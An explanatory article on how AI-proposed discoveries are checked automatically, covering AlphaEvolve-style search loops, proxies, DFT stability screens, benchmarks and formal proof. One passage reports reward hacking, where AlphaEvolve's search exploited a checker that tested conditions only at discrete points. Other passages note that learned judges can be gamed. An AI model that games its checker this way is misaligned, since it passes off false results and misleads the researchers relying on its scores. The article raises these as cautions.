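# Checking AI discoveries automatically: simulators, measurements and benchmark gains

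## What does it mean to check a discovery automatically?

An automatic check of a discovery is a procedure that takes a proposed result, such as a crystal structure, a program or a method for training a neural network, and returns a score or a verdict without a person judging it. Such checks are older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) traces computer simulation, one of the two main kinds of check, back to meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War. AI models now generate millions of proposals, far more than any laboratory can make or any panel of experts can read, so an automatic check often determines which few a person examines.

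A *candidate* is a proposed discovery that nobody has tested yet. The *checker* is the automatic procedure that scores it. Papers on AI systems often call the checker an "evaluator" or "verifier".

### Propose, score, repeat

In many of these systems, the checker is part of a loop. A clear example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and rewrites programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and reports its results on 67 mathematical problems. One example is the search for a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no closed loops of four links. For a problem like that, the search runs as follows.

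1. A researcher supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring function. The score here is the number of links, less a penalty for any triangles or four-link loops.
2. The language model takes some of the better programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
3. The checker runs each new program for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and gives it the score of the best network it finds.
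4. The higher-scoring programs become the raw material for the next round. The cycle repeats until the researcher stops it and reports the best network.

AlphaEvolve cannot modify the scoring function, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system. That protects the function's code but does nothing about a badly chosen function. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the aim of the search as

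$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} V(p),$$

that is, the program $p$, out of all possible programs $\mathcal{P}$, with the highest value of the scoring function $V$. Apart from hints in the written description, whatever the researcher cares about has to be in $V$, because $V$ alone determines which programs survive. The same paper draws the obvious consequence: the method covers only those parts of science that have an evaluator, and evaluators differ a good deal in strength from field to field.

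### Target, proxy and checker

Suppose an AI system proposes a new solid electrolyte, a solid layer that carries lithium ions between a battery's two electrodes and replaces the usual flammable liquid. The *target*, what researchers want, is a battery cell that works and that a factory can make. No program computes whether the material will achieve that. A program can compute the energy of the crystal and, from it, the *energy above the hull*, which is how much higher the material's energy per atom is than that of the most stable mixture of competing phases with the same composition. A value of zero means that, according to the calculation, decomposing into other phases would not lower the material's energy. The energy above the hull is the *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. The checker is the program that computes it, usually by density functional theory (DFT),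 the standard approximate quantum-mechanical method.

It is easy to improve one of these and believe you have improved another. A faster or more exact program gives a better value of the proxy, but it doesn't make the proxy a better guide to what will work in a factory. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) explain in *Matbench Discovery* why they use the energy above the hull as a proxy. Temperature, atomic vibration and disorder also affect whether a material is stable, but calculating their effects for huge numbers of materials takes too much computation. They therefore consider the energy above the hull the best compromise between signal and available data.

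A real screen chains many proxies together. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (2024) describes a search for solid electrolytes that began with 32,598,079 candidates. A stability filter left 589,609. Further filters dealt with electronic and electrochemical properties, the movement of ions, cost and density, and 23 candidates remained. The filter for ion movement shows how far a proxy can stand from the thing it represents. Researchers want lithium to move easily at the temperature of a working battery, around 300 kelvin. The screen instead used the diffusion constant $D$, a measure of how fast the ions spread, at 800 and 1,200 kelvin, and required the ratio of the hotter value to the cooler one to be below 7. If diffusion follows the usual exponential law, with an energy barrier $E$ that each ion must cross and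 Boltzmann's constant $k$, then

$$\frac{D(1200)}{D(800)} = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{800}-\frac{1}{1200}\right)\right],$$

and a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts (eV) gives a ratio of about 6.9. So the ratio stands for the barrier, the barrier stands for conductivity in a much cooler cell, and conductivity is only one of the things a good battery needs. Each step is reasonable, and each can fail for a particular material.

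Unlike AlphaEvolve's loop, this search used scores to remove candidates but not to shape new ones. Chemists later made and measured a family of sodium-lithium yttrium chlorides that the search had identified. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes the work as closer to sequential screening than to a closed loop, and recommends feeding such laboratory results back into the models.

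### Simulators and benchmarks

A *simulator* is a program that computes how a system would behave from a model of its physics or rules. When a researcher uses one to check a claim about the world, such as "this crystal will not decompose", the test depends on that model. In machine-learning research, the usual evidence is a *benchmark gain*, an improvement over earlier methods on a fixed test set or task with an agreed score. It supports a comparative claim, such as that one training method scored higher than others on those cases. The comparison also has to be fair. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a claim from such a system may rest on a weak baseline, or on a result selected afterwards from many attempts.

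In practice the two kinds of check overlap. Matbench Discovery is a benchmark that ranks machine-learning models by how well they predict which crystals are stable. Developers may train a model on a public database of about 154,000 crystals. They then test it on a separate collection, where it receives only a rough arrangement of the atoms, before any calculation has let them settle into place. The correct answers come from DFT, so the model that ranks first on stability is the one that best reproduces the simulator's results. When a model from the Swiss university EPFL took first place, EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) announced "a significant milestone in material science". An entry dated 31 October 2026 now heads the Matbench Discovery leaderboard.

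Gains like these are useful because learned models run orders of magnitude faster than DFT, which saves laboratories a lot of computing. But the benchmark's reference values contain any errors DFT makes, so a model that reproduces those errors is scored as correct. Both kinds of check rely on a proxy. A simulator's output stands in for a material's behaviour, and a benchmark score stands in for a method's performance outside the test.

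### How a check errs

A *false positive* is a candidate that passes the checker but fails on the target. A *false negative* is one that the checker rejects although it would have met the target. A small average error does not guarantee few false positives, as Riebesell and colleagues stress, because many candidates may lie close to the pass mark. Imagine a pass mark of zero and a model that is typically off by 0.03 eV per atom. A material whose correct value is 0.02 will often land on the wrong side, and a laboratory may spend weeks on it. (The "correct" value in their benchmark is itself a DFT value, so a crystal can count as a success there and still fail in the furnace.)

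False negatives are harder to count, since hardly anyone makes a material that the checker has rejected. Designers sometimes loosen a filter to avoid them, which lets through more false positives. *BatteryMat* (2026), a screen for battery cathodes, accepts an average voltage between 3.0 and 4.5 volts but allows any single step of the charging curve to reach 5.5 volts. The voltages come from a *surrogate model*, a fast learned model that imitates a slower simulator, and the margin keeps one high estimate from ruling out an otherwise good material.

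*Held-out data* are test cases kept away from a system while it develops its solution. Testing on them helps detect methods that fit the quirks of the cases they were tuned on and fail on others.

*Reward hacking* means raising the score in a way that does not serve the goal the score stands for. Georgiev and colleagues encountered it with AlphaEvolve and call it a "cheating phenomenon". It arose partly because the checker tested a condition only at discrete points when the condition had to hold everywhere. For example, a function that must never be negative can dip below zero between the test points and still pass. This requires no intention to cheat, because the loop keeps whatever scores well, including results that exploit a flaw in the checker. A successful hack is a false positive found by the search itself. It is a special case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops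 being a good one once people aim at it.

### Verification and validation

Engineers who build simulators check them in two ways, called verification and validation. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, written for users of airflow simulations, gives the definitions that the American aerospace profession adopted in 1998. *Verification* establishes that the program correctly implements and solves the model its developer had in mind. *Validation* establishes how accurately that model represents the real world for its intended uses. Validation requires measurements, but a programmer can do much of the verification at a desk, by testing the program on problems that have exact solutions, or by refining the grid of points in space and time and checking whether the answer converges.

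The glossary also defines *prediction* as the use of a model under conditions for which nobody has validated it. The search for new materials is almost always prediction in this sense, because nobody has measured those materials yet.

In their classic paper *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that testing a model can achieve less than the words "verification" and "validation" suggest. One can verify a proof or an algorithm because it is a closed system, in which every symbol has a fixed meaning. A model of groundwater or of reacting rock is open, because its inputs are incompletely known, it averages away fine structure, and the measurements behind it carry their own assumptions. If such a model disagrees with the data, something is wrong, though it may be impossible to tell what. Agreement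 does not prove the model true, since other models might have agreed as well and two errors inside it may have cancelled out. To conclude that a model is true because its prediction came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. On this view, observations can *confirm* a model, but only in part and by degrees.

They also describe how some hydrologists split their data in two, tune a model on the first part and "verify" it on the held-out second part. The model typically does badly on the second part, so the modellers adjust it again, which turns that part into more tuning data. One review of five studies that compared such models' forecasts with what later happened found that none of the models had predicted accurately.

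Eric Winsberg, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, doubts that verification and validation can be cleanly separated. Modellers sometimes choose equations because they cancel errors in the numerical method, in which case neither can be judged alone. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, objects that even "confirming" a model is the wrong aim, since its makers usually know from the start that parts of it are false. She proposes testing whether a model is *adequate for a purpose*, meaning that people who use it in a given way, in given circumstances, are very likely to achieve a stated goal.

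Parker's standard seems more useful for automatic checks. The 1994 standard is right that no empirical claim is ever verified, but it gives a researcher no way to choose between checkers. Under Parker's standard, a DFT energy can be good enough to cut millions of candidates to a shortlist but much too weak to support announcing a usable electrolyte. Her definition also covers how a checker is used, which matters because a checker that is reliable on materials chosen by chemists may be less reliable on materials that a search has selected for their high scores.

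In current papers, "validated" can mean checked by another simulation. *A Hierarchical Synergistic Deep Learning Framework Integrating Composition, Structure, and Ionic Transport* (2026) narrows 30,364,908 candidate electrolytes to 97 that it describes as validated. That validation is another simulation, which models how the atoms move using forces predicted by a learned model. The paper also compares a key finding with published experiments, but that comparison is separate from the validation of the 97 candidates.

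### Three questions to ask of any check

An automatic check should measure a definite quantity. "Stability" is too vague, but "energy per atom relative to competing phases, computed by DFT" is specific enough. It also helps to ask who chose the quantity. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that people choose to optimise an electrolyte's conductivity ahead of its stability at interfaces or its ease of manufacture, and the AI system inherits that choice.

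*How does it err?* A single accuracy figure rarely answers this. Readers need to know how often the check passes bad candidates and fails good ones, and what happens near the pass mark. They also need to know what the evaluators counted as the truth when measuring those rates, and whether they tested ordinary candidates or the winners of a long search.

*What does passing leave untested?* Passing leaves much about the electrolyte untested. Bisht and colleagues mention resistance at the boundaries between crystal grains, unwanted phases that form when the powder is fired, and metal filaments that grow through the material from the electrode. A DFT calculation takes hours, while an attempt at synthesis can take months and yields a result that needs interpreting. A benchmark gain leaves every task and setting outside the benchmark untested. Passing leaves the least untested in mathematics. A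 proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, finishes within seconds, and a person then has to judge only whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant and whether the result was worth having.

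## Which fields have an automatic check for discoveries?

Mathematics and programming have the strongest automatic checks, because a computer can test the finished proof or program directly. In chemistry, materials science and engineering, a computer usually tests a model of the proposed molecule, material or design, and only a measurement can show how the real one behaves. Much of biology, medicine and social science has no quick check.

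Ding and colleagues rank the available checks, which they call verification signals, in eight tiers, from strongest to weakest:

1. a formal verifier, which accepts only valid proofs
2. executable tests, which run a program and compare the result with what it should do
3. a physical measurement or a simulator
4. source grounding, which compares a claim with the documents it cites
5. a proxy reward, often a score from a model trained to recognise good results
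6. the judgement of a human expert
7. weak signals, such as agreement between several AI agents
8. the AI model's own opinion of its work

The tiers are ordered by whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true, and by whether a system can pass without being right. They apply to checks, so a single system can fall into several. For example, an AI system that runs a telescope gets a physical test of its decision about where to look, because the follow-up observation either finds something or doesn't, but often nothing tests its interpretation of the light the telescope collects.

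| Field | Usual check | Time and cost of one check | What it can get wrong | What a pass leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A proof assistant | Seconds, at almost no cost | The formal statement may differ from the intended one | Whether the theorem matters |
| Programs and constructions | Running and scoring the candidate | Often seconds; sometimes hours on many processors | Gaps in the test that a search can exploit | Untested inputs; whether the gain matters |
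| Design by simulation | A simulator, or stored results from one | Under a millisecond to about 10 seconds for fast simulators; hours for DFT | Simplified or mistaken physics | Whether anyone can make the design, and whether it works |
| Automated laboratories | A measurement on a real sample | Materials, robot and instrument time; up to months for a new synthesis | Misread measurements | Other properties and conditions |
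| Much of biology, medicine and social science | Expert or model judgement | An expert's working time, or seconds for a model; years for a clinical trial | Bias; persuasive but wrong arguments | Often, whether the conclusion is true |

### Formal proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks proofs. Someone writes the theorem in the assistant's formal language. An AI system then proposes a proof, and the kernel accepts or rejects it regardless of how confidently it is worded. Developers therefore also use the kernel during training, keeping only the attempts it accepts.

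In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues took one result all the way from discovery to formal proof with three Google DeepMind systems. The problem concerns Kakeya sets. Take a grid of $p \times p \times p$ points, where $p$ is a prime number and the coordinates wrap around at the edges. How few points can a set have if it contains a line in every direction? AlphaEvolve found several general constructions. Deep Think, a reasoning model, derived formulas for their sizes and wrote proofs, and AlphaProof turned one of these proofs into Lean. One of the new constructions shows that, when $p$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4, the smallest set has at most

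$$\frac{1}{4}p^3 + \frac{7}{8}p^2 - \frac{1}{8}$$

points. For $p = 13$ that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points.

The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, followed by an unspecified term that grows in proportion to $p$. So the new construction improves only the smallest part of the formula. Mathematicians may find the construction interesting, but Lean's check doesn't show that it is, because a correct proof of a trivial fact would also pass.

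Producing a formal proof can also be much harder than checking it. AlphaProof succeeded in three dimensions because the argument was long but elementary, and Lean's mathematical library already contained the facts it needed. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof at the time, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

The main remaining source of error is translating ordinary mathematics into Lean. Suppose a formal theorem begins "for every set with properties A and B", but no set has both properties. Lean will accept a proof of this worthless theorem because no set can be a counterexample.

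### Programs and constructions

A checker can often score a program by running it, and a mathematical construction by computing its properties. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, combined this kind of check with a language model in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of grid points with no three in a line. It also found better rules for bin packing, the task of fitting items into as few containers as possible.

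The more computing time each check takes, the fewer candidates a search can try. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with FunSearch. FunSearch rewrote a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of samples from a small language model, so each check had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines. It needs only thousands of samples, and its checks can run for hours on many processors.

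Ye, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery*, study how best to spend a fixed number of checks. Their system, SimpleTES, runs $C$ separate searches side by side. At each step of a search, the language model writes $K$ candidates, the checker scores them all, and the search continues from the best. If each search has $L$ steps, the number of checks is roughly

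$$N \approx C \times L \times K.$$

With four candidates at each step, a budget of 3,200 checks is enough for 32 searches of 25 steps or 8 searches of 100 steps. Running 32 searches explores more starting ideas, while running 8 refines each idea for longer.

SimpleTES used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models to find state-of-the-art solutions across 21 problems in six domains. The public code, WILL's *SimpleTES*, lists them as quantum-circuit compilation, programs for graphics processors, algorithm engineering, mathematical analysis, combinatorial construction and data science. One result more than doubled the speed of a widely used algorithm for LASSO, a statistical method that fits a model while setting many of its coefficients to zero.

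SimpleTES designed routing rules for quantum circuits. On many quantum chips, an operation on two qubits works only if they are neighbours, so the compiler inserts SWAP gates, which exchange the states of neighbouring qubits until the right pair is together. The new rules cut this gate overhead by 24.5%. A computer can easily count the gates, but the count alone does not show how well the circuit runs on a noisy chip.

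Five months later, *EvoDuet* (Jeong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reported a router that needs 14,835 SWAPs, 2.31% fewer than the 15,186 needed by the released SimpleTES program. Both numbers come from the same checker, which makes the comparison easy to trust. EvoDuet lets the language model search the web for useful methods and predict the score that each document will lead to. In 29 of 82 runs, documents that the model expected to help led to much worse candidates. Running the candidates revealed the mistakes, but in a field without such a check, researchers might have had only the model's predictions.

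These searches can be inexpensive, and checking their results can be quick. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) limited checks of mathematical constructions to 10 or 20 seconds, and the language model took longer to write the candidates than the computer took to check them. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a method that keeps training a model on one problem, which costs a few hundred dollars each time. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published bound for one fairly simple inequality with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model.

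A good scoring function takes thought to design, even if it is inexpensive to run. One of AlphaEvolve's problems involved arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of touching cylinders, treats a near miss the same as a wide one. The mathematicians got better results by scoring the distances between the cylinders, which rewards each small improvement. They also had to design some checkers to steer the search away from trivial solutions.

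A checker that times one component can measure how much faster it runs, but not how much the improvement matters overall. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made an important component of Google's Gemini models run 23% faster, which shortened their training by only 1%, so the component must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling method that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. This percentage is smaller, but it applies to a vast amount of computing.

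A high score can also be a poor guide to mathematical value. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve best at constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had found because of the time and effort required. On a problem related to Kakeya sets, its first attempt in three dimensions gave a promising but complicated construction, which was more useful as a source of ideas than its score suggested. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and reached a better result, which led to a separate paper.

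### Design by simulation

In inverse design, engineers start with what they want a design to do and search for one that does it. In *SCIDESIGNBENCH* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026), a language model proposes such designs and one of 14 scientific simulators or predictors scores them. Some of these, such as the one for optical coatings, solve exact equations. Others solve a simplified model or apply formulas fitted to data. Most take less than a millisecond per check. The slowest, docking, estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein and takes one to ten seconds.

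Fast simulators can also train a model. Van Dijk and Vrkic first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on examples of successful designs. They then used the simulator's scores as rewards. For each goal, the model produces a group of designs, and training compares each design with the rest of its group:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward for design $k$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the drug-property task, a design earned one point for each target it met and five more for meeting them all. If four designs in a group meet one, one, two and three of three targets, their rewards are 1, 1, 2 and 8, and their values of $A$ are about −0.7, −0.7, −0.3 and 1.7. Training makes the model more likely to produce designs like the fourth and less likely to produce the others.

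The success rate rose from 30% to 41% on drug-property optimisation, from 24% to 36% on dosing design and from 42% to 59% on docking. The starting figures were measured after the model's first round of training on examples, so the gains come from the simulator's feedback. The 41% is from step 700 of an 800-step run and the 36% is from step 600 of another, so these may be the best scores reached during training. On the hardest docking tasks, the success rate stayed at zero.

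The drug-property task shows how little a simulator may cover. It is called ADMET, for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity, which help determine whether a molecule can serve as a medicine. The checker calculates simpler quantities, such as molecular weight, the number of rings and how readily the molecule dissolves in fat, and measures none of the five properties directly. Chemists use these quantities as rough guides, but a model can learn to meet every target and still propose a toxic molecule. Van Dijk and Vrkic saw no reward hacking, and the molecules looked chemically plausible, but nobody made or tested them. The dosing simulator calculates the drug's concentration in the blood from fixed rates of absorption and clearance, although these rates vary between real patients.

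Models can also use a simulator's feedback without any training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, met all the targets in 29.0% of tasks when it had to answer in one step. With three attempts of up to five rounds each, and feedback after every round, it met them in 66.5%. Some of that increase probably comes from having more tries, since a task counted as solved if any of up to 15 designs succeeded.

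When a simulator is slow, researchers can reuse its earlier results. In *Mat-Pref*, Leung, Kim and Park (2026) built 10,837 multiple-choice questions from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations. One question offers four metals to replace the strontium in strontium titanate. The right answer is the metal whose compound has the most negative *formation energy*, its energy relative to the separate elements. The stored values are −3.510 eV per atom for calcium, −3.470 for barium, −3.120 for lead and −2.450 for cadmium. A model gets a reward of 1 for picking calcium and 0 for any other answer.

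Each check is only a look-up, and training cost less than $50 in total. On three families of crystals absent from training, the rewards raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 47.9% to 71.6%. The best of four much larger models scored 45.4% without this training. A harder test used questions about the *band gap*, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity, for compounds on which the model had been trained only for formation energy. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 60.0%, compared with 53.3% for the best larger model.

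Like the Matbench Discovery rankings, these scores measure agreement with DFT. Leung and colleagues kept questions in which the best two answers differ by as little as 0.02 eV per atom, which is less than DFT's typical error. In the example above, calcium and barium differ by 0.04 eV per atom. When two answers are close, the reward may train the model to give the wrong one. The calculations also assume absolute zero. A material with a low formation energy may still decompose into other compounds, which takes a separate calculation to check, and chemists may not be able to make it.

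### Automated laboratories

In an automated or "self-driving" laboratory, the check is a measurement. Software chooses a composition and a processing method, robots make and measure the sample, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Ding and colleagues describe an early system that made thin films for electronics and varied their composition and processing to increase the mobility of electric charge. If the software predicted that a film would perform well but the measurement showed that it did not, the measurement overrode the prediction.

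Passing a physical measurement is much stronger evidence than passing a simulation, because errors in the theory no longer determine the result. But the check still covers only what the instrument measured. A film with high charge mobility may degrade within a week, and a trend may not continue outside the range of conditions that the robots tried. Some measurements also need interpretation. After the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic compounds, reported dozens of successful syntheses, critics questioned how it had identified its products.

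Physical checks use up materials and instrument time, require repairs, and are slow, so a laboratory cannot try millions of candidates as FunSearch did. They are also rare in the literature on AI systems that do research. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found nine that ran a closed loop without human direction. Only one, a materials system called CAMEO that predates language-model agents, had an externally validated measurement inside the loop. Their sample concentrates on computing research, so it probably understates how common such systems are in other fields.

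### Fields without a cheap check

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checks cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A cell experiment may show that a compound kills cancer cells in a dish without showing whether it would help a patient. An AI system that learns from such tests gets little feedback and has to wait for it.

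Some claims cannot be checked yet, such as an AI system's prediction of the outcome of a clinical trial that nobody has run. Developers often ask such systems to show their evidence instead. A reviewer can then confirm that a chest X-ray contains the cloudy patch the system cites, but the diagnosis may still be wrong. Similarly, a system that reviews published studies may classify every study correctly and still reach a false conclusion, because journals published the positive results and left out the negative ones.

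Social science has the same difficulty with questions of cause. A computer can rerun the statistics in a study of a school reform and catch arithmetic mistakes, but it cannot determine what would have happened without the reform. Researchers have to judge whether the comparison group was fair, and they often disagree.

Some developers use another AI model as the judge. This takes seconds, but such judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves. They can still help to decide what to test. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses Google's AI co-scientist, which holds tournaments between biomedical hypotheses and gives each a rating like a chess player's. The ratings determine which hypotheses the system develops further, and experiments later test a selection of them. The paper argues that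 every automated research system should separate guiding the search from testing the results, because a system that works to raise a score will also find the score's flaws. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, one automatic evaluator could do most of both jobs, because a computer can check relatively easily whether a program is valid and how well it performs.

### Where the ranking could be disputed

The third tier is the easiest to dispute because it groups measurements with simulators, and the two belong in separate tiers, at least for claims about the physical world. A measurement can contradict the model from which a simulator derives its results. When a DFT calculation and a careful experiment disagree about a crystal, chemists usually believe the experiment.

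The survey's ranking of human experts is also doubtful. It places them below learned scoring models, even though it acknowledges that these models can fail without warning on unfamiliar cases and that AI systems can learn to exploit them. Its reason is that a persuasive AI system can mislead a person, which is a real danger when a tired reviewer reads a long paper. But the mathematicians who checked the four-dimensional Kakeya proof line by line produced much better evidence than a learned score would have. The survey also ranks source grounding above experts, although a claim can cite a genuine paper and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

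Ding and colleagues could fairly reply that they rank checks by how hard they are to fool, whatever the field, and by that standard executable tests do belong above measurements. But a check that is hard to fool may measure something of little importance. A program that computes a molecule's weight is almost never wrong, but a slow, noisy experiment on liver cells would give a drug developer more information about toxicity.

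## How does a simulator judge whether a predicted material is stable?

A crystal counts as stable in a simulation if its atoms could not lower their energy either by separating into other compounds or by shifting slightly within the same compound. Each possibility needs its own calculation, and a crystal can pass one and fail the other. A further calculation estimates whether the material has the property researchers want.

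Take a proposed compound A₃B, with three atoms of element A for every atom of element B.

### From a proposed structure to an energy

The proposal is a short list of numbers. Three edge lengths and three angles describe the unit cell, the small block that repeats to fill the crystal (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025, *Generative models for crystalline materials*). The list also gives the element and position of each atom in the cell. Most proposals describe a perfectly ordered crystal, although in many real compounds different elements share the same sites.

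The proposed positions are rarely quite right, so the first step is *relaxation*. The program computes the force on each atom, moves the atoms and adjusts the cell to reduce the forces, then repeats. For *Crystoria*, a collection of 2.6 million relaxed crystals, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) stopped relaxing each crystal when the largest force fell below 0.03 eV per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre). Relaxation finds only the nearest energy minimum, so it will miss any quite different arrangement of A₃B that has a lower energy.

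DFT usually supplies the forces and the final energy. Tracking every electron's effect on every other is feasible only for tiny systems, so DFT works with the electron density, the average number of electrons in each region of space. DFT would be exact if anyone knew the exact formula for one term, which covers the subtler effects of electrons on one another. Researchers use an approximate formula, called a *functional*. Many large databases rely on a fast one called PBE. A newer functional, r²SCAN, is usually more accurate but slower.

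### The convex hull

An energy means little until there is something to compare it with. The first comparison is with the pure elements. The formation energy per atom is

$$E_f = \frac{E_{\text{cell}} - \sum_i n_i E_i}{\sum_i n_i},$$

where $E_{\text{cell}}$ is the energy of the relaxed unit cell, $n_i$ is the number of atoms of element $i$ in it, and $E_i$ is the energy per atom of that element in its pure form. Pure elements therefore have a formation energy of zero. Suppose the result for A₃B is −0.45 eV per atom. The compound then has a lower energy than separate A and B.

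Comparing a compound only with its pure elements is seldom enough to judge whether it is stable. Bartel, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *The role of decomposition reactions in assessing first-principles predictions of solid stability*, analysed 56,791 compounds in the Materials Project. Pure elements were the sole competitors for only 3% of them, and the rest had to be compared with at least one other compound.

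The *convex hull* takes all the competitors into account. At each composition it gives the lowest average energy that the atoms could reach by dividing themselves among known phases:

$$E_{\text{hull}} = \min \sum_j w_j E_{f,j}.$$

Here $E_{f,j}$ is the formation energy of phase $j$ and $w_j$ is the share of the atoms that go into it. The shares must add up to one and reproduce the candidate's overall composition. The candidate's energy above the hull is $E_f - E_{\text{hull}}$. On a plot of formation energy against composition for phases of two elements, the hull is the line a string would form if pulled tight beneath the points.

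Suppose that AB is the only other known compound and has a formation energy of −1.0 eV per atom. The four atoms in A₃B could separate into two atoms of pure A, at 0 eV each, and two atoms in AB, at −1.0 eV each. The average is −0.5 eV per atom, so the candidate, at −0.45, is 0.05 above the hull, and decomposing would lower its energy slightly. Screens usually accept materials up to a limit of between about 0.02 and 0.2 eV per atom above the hull, according to Bartel and colleagues. The candidate passes at a common threshold of 0.1.

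Then someone finds A₂B, at −0.9. The four atoms could now become three atoms in A₂B and one of pure A, which averages

$$\frac{3 \times (-0.9) + 0}{4} = -0.675.$$

The same candidate is now 0.225 eV per atom above the hull and fails, although neither its energy nor the program that computed it has changed. Whether a candidate passes always depends on which competing materials people have found so far.

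Google DeepMind's GNoME project, described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), encountered this effect on a large scale. The team trained neural networks to predict crystal energies, beginning with about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project. They used the networks to filter more than a billion candidates, computed the energies of the most promising ones with DFT, and used the results as training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

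GNoME found 2.2 million structures below the hull that existed before the project. But these structures also competed with one another, and only 381,000 lay on the updated hull. They displaced at least 5,000 materials that existing databases had listed as stable. The 381,000 is the better figure for new stable predictions, although Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that future discoveries could displace some of those too.

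Even today's databases differ on whether some compounds are stable. For *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted compounds and compared each one's energy with a hull built from all other compositions. A negative value means the compound is stable by that margin. For YCoSi, a compound of yttrium, cobalt and silicon, the value is −0.043 eV per atom in the Open Quantum Materials Database, −0.031 in Alexandria and +0.017 in the Materials Project. Ti₂Pt₈Ge is stable in two of the databases, but in Alexandria it is 0.103 above the hull and would fail even the 0.1 threshold. Missing competitors could explain such differences, but the databases also use different DFT settings and may not contain the same arrangements of atoms for a given formula.

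### Vibrations

After relaxation, the net force on each atom is negligible. The same is true of a ball balanced on top of a hill, so researchers also need to know whether moving the atoms slightly would raise or lower the energy.

In Crystoria, the program shifts atoms by 0.01 ångström in a block of repeated unit cells and records how the forces on their neighbours change. From these changes it calculates the crystal's *phonons*, the patterns in which its atoms can vibrate together. A pattern with stiffness $\kappa$ and effective mass $m$ has the frequency

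$$\omega = \sqrt{\kappa/m}.$$

If a displacement raises the energy, $\kappa$ is positive and the atoms swing back. If it lowers the energy, $\kappa$ is negative and the frequency is imaginary. A crystal with such an *imaginary mode* is dynamically unstable, because its atoms can move into a lower-energy arrangement without crossing an energy barrier. Small imaginary values can be numerical noise, so Pang and colleagues class a crystal as unstable only if the magnitude of an imaginary frequency exceeds 0.3 terahertz.

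A crystal with low energy can still fail the vibration test. Of the 980,560 Crystoria structures within 0.01 eV per atom of the hull, 19% were dynamically unstable. Conversely, 339,576 structures passed even though they were more than 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. In a smaller search, *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) started with 298 candidates that had passed a thermodynamic test, and 187 also passed the vibration test. Crystals proposed by AI models pass much less often. *PhononBench* (2025) identified 32,995 that were dynamically stable, about a quarter of the 133,838 that Pang and colleagues say it evaluated.

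These large surveys used fast learned models to compute the forces. Pang and colleagues compared theirs with DFT on 9,958 crystals. The two agreed in 95% of cases, but the learned model labelled as stable about 15% of the crystals that DFT found unstable. PhononBench's comparison found that another model instead labelled far too many crystals unstable.

An imaginary mode does not always rule a material out. The standard calculation applies at absolute zero, and heat can stabilize some structures. Barium titanate, a ceramic used in capacitors, is cubic above about 120°C, even though the calculation gives the cubic structure imaginary modes. Displacing the atoms along an imaginary mode can also lead to a stable, less symmetrical version of the same compound, so a screen that discards the original structure may miss a good material.

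### The wanted property

A stable crystal may still lack the properties an application needs, so the screen computes those next. For a solar cell or a light-emitting diode, they include the band gap, which is the energy an electron needs to become free to carry current.

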